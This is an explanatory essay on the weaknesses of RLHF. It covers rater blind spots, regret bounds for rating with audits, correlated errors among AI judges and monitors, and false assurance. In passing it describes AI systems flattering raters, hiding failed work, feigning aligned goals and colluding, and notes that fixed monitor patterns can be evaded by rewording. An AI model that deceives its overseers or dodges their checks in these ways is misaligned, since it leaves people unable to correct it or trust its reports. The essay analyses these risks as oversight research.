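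In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) asked patients how they were after their appointments. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Some clinicians had an AI assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Among patients who answered a follow-up survey, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

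The doctors' reviews were ratings, and they showed a clear benefit. The patients' reports reflected the true value of the advice more closely but were much noisier, because most people get better anyway and some stay ill despite good care. If the real difference is half a percentage point, a simple comparison would need about 24,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A developer could collect that many thumbs-up ratings in an afternoon, but that many answers to "are you feeling better?" would take months, and the model may have changed by then.

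## How far several imperfect checks cover one another

Raters, classifiers, reasoning monitors and patient surveys all miss some harm. A developer who combines several of them hopes each will catch what the others miss. Combining them makes sense if better ratings alone can't close the gaps in RLHF and the other checks don't have the same gaps.

### Problems that better practice can fix

In their 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues listed 23 problems with RLHF. They called 13 tractable because developers could address them with better methods while still using RLHF. They considered the other 10 fundamental because overcoming them would require a method that was no longer RLHF, so developers should avoid these problems or compensate for them with other safety measures. They described the distinction as soft, and later evidence has changed the assessment of several problems.

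| Problem | Label in 2023 | Reason for the label | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters see only part of what happened | Tractable | Developers can show raters everything the model observed | Harder than it looked, because agents' records are long and omit later consequences |
| Raters have biases that models can pander to | Tractable | Developers can select and train raters better | Harder, because ordinary people rate flattering advice more highly |
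| A few raters can corrupt the data | Tractable | Developers can select raters and check their work | Harder with user ratings, since 2% of simulated users were enough to teach a model to exploit them |
| Attackers can exploit the model | Tractable | Developers can train for robustness | Largely borne out, though attacks still sometimes succeed |
| People can't judge difficult work well | Fundamental | Human ability is limited | Eased by AI critics and debate, but not solved |
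| People can be misled | Fundamental | Training puts pressure on human weaknesses | Supported by experiments in which wrong programs became more convincing |
| Models may misbehave in new situations | Fundamental | Training data can't cover every situation | Eased, since well-chosen data cut misbehaviour in one set of tests from 22% to about 1% |

The label for partial observability now looks the most optimistic. Showing raters everything the model observed can't reveal consequences it never observed, and hindsight simulation can reveal them only where a simulator can predict the outcome.

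Choosing raters more carefully helps against a contractor with unusual prejudices, but not against a liking for flattery that most people share. It also isn't an option for a company that trains on user ratings, because the company can't choose its users.

Casper and colleagues seem right to call the difficulty of judging hard tasks a fundamental problem, meaning one that can be solved only by a method that is no longer RLHF. They cite an experiment in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having unlimited time. Verifiable rewards are one such method, and they avoid this weakness in mathematics and programming by replacing human judgement.

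### Why more ratings may not help

In an example from the survey, a rater always values answer A at 1. Answer B is worth 10, but the rater notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks it worthless. The rater therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons, and collecting more comparisons would only make the developer more certain that A wins.

The theory of partial-monitoring games covers such problems in general. In each round, a learner chooses an action and an opponent chooses an outcome. The learner knows the loss for every combination but never sees the outcome or the loss, only a signal that may or may not depend on the outcome. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss from repeating the single action that was best in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret shrinks towards zero.

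A small game illustrates how this could apply to ratings, though it is not a published result about RLHF. The rater sees one answer at a time and can approve or reject it. Flawed answers look exactly like sound ones, and the rater never finds out which were flawed. The rater loses one point for approving a flawed answer or rejecting a sound one.

Suppose the rater judges T answers and approves a fraction a of them. Nothing the rater sees depends on whether the answers are sound, so a would be the same if all were sound or all were flawed. If all are flawed, regret is aT, because rejecting everything would have avoided every error. If all are sound, regret is (1 − a)T. The two sum to T, so at least one is T/2 or more, and the worst-case average regret per answer is at least 1/2, however many answers the rater judges.

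Now give the rater a third option, an audit that costs c and reveals the truth about one answer.

| Action | Cost if the answer is sound | Cost if it is flawed | What the rater learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Reject | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Audit | c | c | The truth |

If the loss c from each audit is above 0 but below 1/2, regret grows as the square root of T, apart from logarithmic factors. When about half the answers are flawed, a guess adds an average loss of 1/2, so an audit adds less loss and also provides information.

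If c is above 1/2, an audit always adds more loss than it saves on the answer being audited, and regret grows as T^(2/3). The exponent follows from a rough calculation. Auditing m randomly chosen answers adds a loss of about m. The estimated share of flawed answers will then be off by about 1/√m, so if the true share is close to half, the rater may pick the wrong action and lose about 1/√m on each remaining answer, or T/√m in total. More audits increase the first loss and reduce the second, and the two are equal when m = T^(2/3).

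The table shows the average regret per answer, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Answers judged | No audit | Audit with c above 1/2 | Audit with c below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

These rates agree with a theorem that Antos, Bartók and colleagues proved for nearly all games with two outcomes in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011). The theorem concerns the actions that remain after discarding any that some mixture of the others matches or beats on every outcome. If only one action remains, regret is zero. If more remain, they are ordered by their loss on one outcome, and regret grows as √T unless two neighbouring actions in this order both reveal nothing about the outcome. In that case, regret grows as T^(2/3) if some action in the game, even a discarded one, reveals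 the outcome, and in proportion to T if none does.

Choosing between approval and rejection by coin toss gives an average loss of 1/2, whether the answer is sound or flawed. An audit with a smaller loss stays in the order, between approval and rejection. An audit with a larger loss drops out, and approval and rejection become neighbours. The theorem excludes an audit with a loss of exactly 1/2, which ties with the coin toss. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with the same losses, in which a spam filter can request the correct label of an email, and also puts the boundary at 1/2.

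A separate audit isn't always necessary. In another game that Antos and colleagues analyse, an orchard can either sell an apple untested or taste it. Tasting reveals whether the apple is rotten but makes it unsellable. Regret again grows as √T. A company that investigated every rejected answer, and so learned which rejections were mistakes, would get the same kind of feedback as the orchard.

Real faults are in some ways easier to catch than those in the game and in some ways harder. Most leave some trace that raters can learn to recognise, and more ratings help with those. But the opponent in the theorem doesn't react to the learner, whereas RLHF changes the model to win more approval, and no real audit always reveals the truth. The game fits best when a fault leaves no trace in what the rater sees, as when an assistant hides a failed installation. More comparisons of the same kind can't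 resolve the related ambiguity in Lang and colleagues' theory, but a modest number of observations of a different kind may be enough. Even if audits are expensive, the rough calculation gives about 10,000 of them for a million answers.

### What a second check adds

Engineers call using several layers of protection "defence in depth". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection depends on whether the layers fail independently. If ten independent checks each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the ten always fail in the same cases, they still fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

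Most real checks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful answers, and the second misses 60% of those that the first missed. Then 6% (0.10 × 0.60) get past both, compared with 1% if the checks were independent. A second check that missed 30% of harmful answers independently of the first would be better, because only 3% would get past both. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour methods that fail in unusual ways over more reliable methods that fail in familiar ways.

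Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap for checks on actions that AI agents propose, such as deleting a database. The test set contained 560 actions that a check should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but only 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

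Yang converts such results into the number of independent checks that would miss the same share of cases. For two equally good checks, this number is the logarithm of the share of cases both miss divided by the logarithm of the share one misses. In the earlier example, where each check misses 10% of cases and both miss 6%, the pair is equivalent to log 0.06 / log 0.10, or about 1.2 independent checks. In Yang's data, two AI judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent checks, and a judge paired with the fixed patterns was equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1.

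Improving one check may not help the combined checks catch more. When Yang extended the patterns to cover cloud systems, their miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% (on a stricter count of misses), but they caught no more of the actions that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions, yet for each group of three judges, it caught two or three that the group had missed.

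Anyone who knows the fixed patterns can word an action to avoid them all. Yang did not test an attacker who adapts, and developers had already used some of the test cases to improve the patterns. The patterns missed 52.9% of a separate set of cases that they weren't designed for. Yang also couldn't tell how much of the overlap between AI judges came from similar reasoning and how much came from some cases being harder.

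Research suggests that AI models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap between models that come from the same developer, have the same basic design, or are more accurate. A developer who picks the two most accurate models as judges may therefore pick two that make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models like themselves.

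Using a different kind of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for making decisions and found that their errors were correlated, even with the vendors' stronger models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment that combined five AI-written programs by majority vote. The vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs' errors had been independent. According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), it is still an open question whether the layers around AI agents fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

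Each added check also brings false alarms. If any one of ten independent checks can block an answer, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, together they block 9.6% of harmless answers. Correlation helps here, because checks that wrongly flag the same answers block fewer in total.

### Better ratings or another check

When checks overlap heavily, improving the first one can help more than adding another. If more time and better training cut the share of harmful answers that raters miss in the 6% example from 10% to 5%, the raters alone would miss fewer than the original raters and the second check did together.

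Feedback from clinicians, evidence found by an AI fact-checker and more accurate rewards have all brought improvements of this kind. Casper and colleagues suggest other methods, such as having raters mark the faulty part of an answer and rewarding sound intermediate steps. They also think people may need to give rewards directly, rather than through a reward model, in some safety-critical situations.

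Better ratings help most with errors that a careful person would recognise. They help much less with flattery that a well-informed rater enjoys, or with consequences that nobody has seen yet. If raters miss 10% of harmful answers, adding an independent check that also misses 10% would reduce the share missed by both to 1%. To match that without the second check, raters would have to miss only a tenth as many harmful answers as they do now.

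### Weaknesses that RLHF shares with other training methods

Casper and colleagues recommend layering safety measures with uncorrelated failures, but warn that these may be hard to find because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods. To examine this overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven training and design methods under seven conditions that might make them fail. The table shows four of the methods and six of the conditions. One of the four methods, representation engineering, finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

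| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The model pretends to share human goals from early in training | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
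| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training generalises in a dangerous way | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

AI feedback has all five of RLHF's weaknesses in this table, plus collusion. Replacing human raters with AI judges therefore looks like a poor way to add an independent layer, although it may improve ordinary performance. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since dangerous generalisation is the only condition here that threatens both. The seventh condition is that developers may refuse to spend money or give up performance for safety. Dung and Mai don't consider this a weakness of RLHF, because companies already use it to make their products more helpful.

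The classification is based on argument, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. The label "may fail" gives no failure rate, so two methods that may fail under the same condition could still fail in mostly different cases. Some entries will change with new evidence. Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate, but Google DeepMind's later experiment with a critic gives some support for including debate among the layers.

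Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, so their table doesn't show how far monitors share the weaknesses of RLHF. A monitor is less likely to share them if it has evidence that raters lack. A second AI judge that read only the report from the agent with the fake return label would probably accept it, as a rater would. A program that opened the attachment would be much less likely to make the same mistake, even if it could assess nothing else about the task.

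### Safety as a property of the whole system

An answer about the maximum dose of a painkiller may be useful in a hospital but dangerous in an app for teenagers. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including the product, the people it affects and the institutions that run it. Raters usually judge answers without this context, and a rating made without it cannot establish that an answer is safe.

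Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues borrow the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's idea of a "curse of flexibility" in software. Software can do many more things than people can make it do safely, and as it grows more complex, nobody can fully state what it should and shouldn't do. An airline's booking assistant can have a clear rule never to report a booking without a confirmation number. But a general chatbot gives medical advice, writes love letters and plays characters in stories, and agreeing with the user may be right in one of these roles and harmful in another. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues doubt that any amount of RLHF would let a general system reliably tell such cases apart.

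Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues recommend smaller models with limited purposes, for which developers could write and test proper requirements. This would make many products easier to check, but it would also remove much of what people value in a general assistant, and someone would have to test each model. A company can get part of the benefit by putting a general model into a narrow product with its own rules and permissions. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also want developers to judge outcomes instead of outputs, and they welcome hindsight simulation as a step in that direction. Their claim that language models can't reason has not held up, but their argument about context doesn't depend on it.

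Events at AI companies support much of this view. A system prompt made Claude Fable 5.1 safer without any change to the model, and OpenAI's sycophantic update involved failures in both the reward and the launch process. Still, changes to the surrounding system can't fully make up for a bad model. An assistant that conceals failures makes every product built on it less safe, and the people responsible for those products may be unable to correct it.

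### False assurance

RLHF may also make a model look safer than it is, because training removes only the faults that raters notice. Casper and colleagues point out that developers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to judge the results. This test relies on human approval, just as the training did, so it tends to miss the same faults.

Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 answers are flawed, and raters would catch 900 of these and miss 100. Suppose also that training removes 95% of the flawed answers raters would catch and none of those they would miss.

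| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers that raters catch | 900 | 45 |
| Flawed answers that raters miss | 100 | 100 |
| All flawed answers | 1,000 | 145 |
| Share of flawed answers that raters miss | 10% | 69% |

The model appears 20 times as reliable by the raters' count, but it is actually about seven times as reliable. The raters now miss most of the remaining flawed answers, even though they are no worse at their job. An independent check that missed 10% of flawed answers would still find about 130 of the 145 that remain.

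A sevenfold improvement is still valuable, so false assurance is not by itself a reason to avoid RLHF. False assurance does harm when it changes what people do with the model. If the company gave the model ten times as much work because of the raters' count, flawed answers would rise from 1,000 to 1,450. The increase would be larger if training also made hidden faults more common, as it can with flattery.

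Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues make a broader version of this argument. They say AI companies and researchers often present RLHF as a way to ensure that models conform to human values, and warn that treating it as a complete solution may be counterproductive. They also think RLHF encourages models to offer explanations that look like insight into their own workings but may not be. A rater may trust an answer more because of such an explanation, even if the explanation has little to do with how the model produced the answer.

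Some of RLHF's inventors made more modest claims for it. Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper, later called it a "basic solution" meant to help researchers move on to harder problems. Whether RLHF misleads people therefore depends partly on what companies say about it and what evidence they publish.

Casper and colleagues propose that companies disclose how they selected and trained their raters and chose the examples, how consistent the ratings were, and how the reward model and policy performed under deliberate attack. They also propose that companies report audits, expected failures and plans for monitoring after release. Companies could give sensitive details to auditors privately. With this information, an auditor could check whether a safety claim rested on anything besides the kind of human judgement used to train the model.
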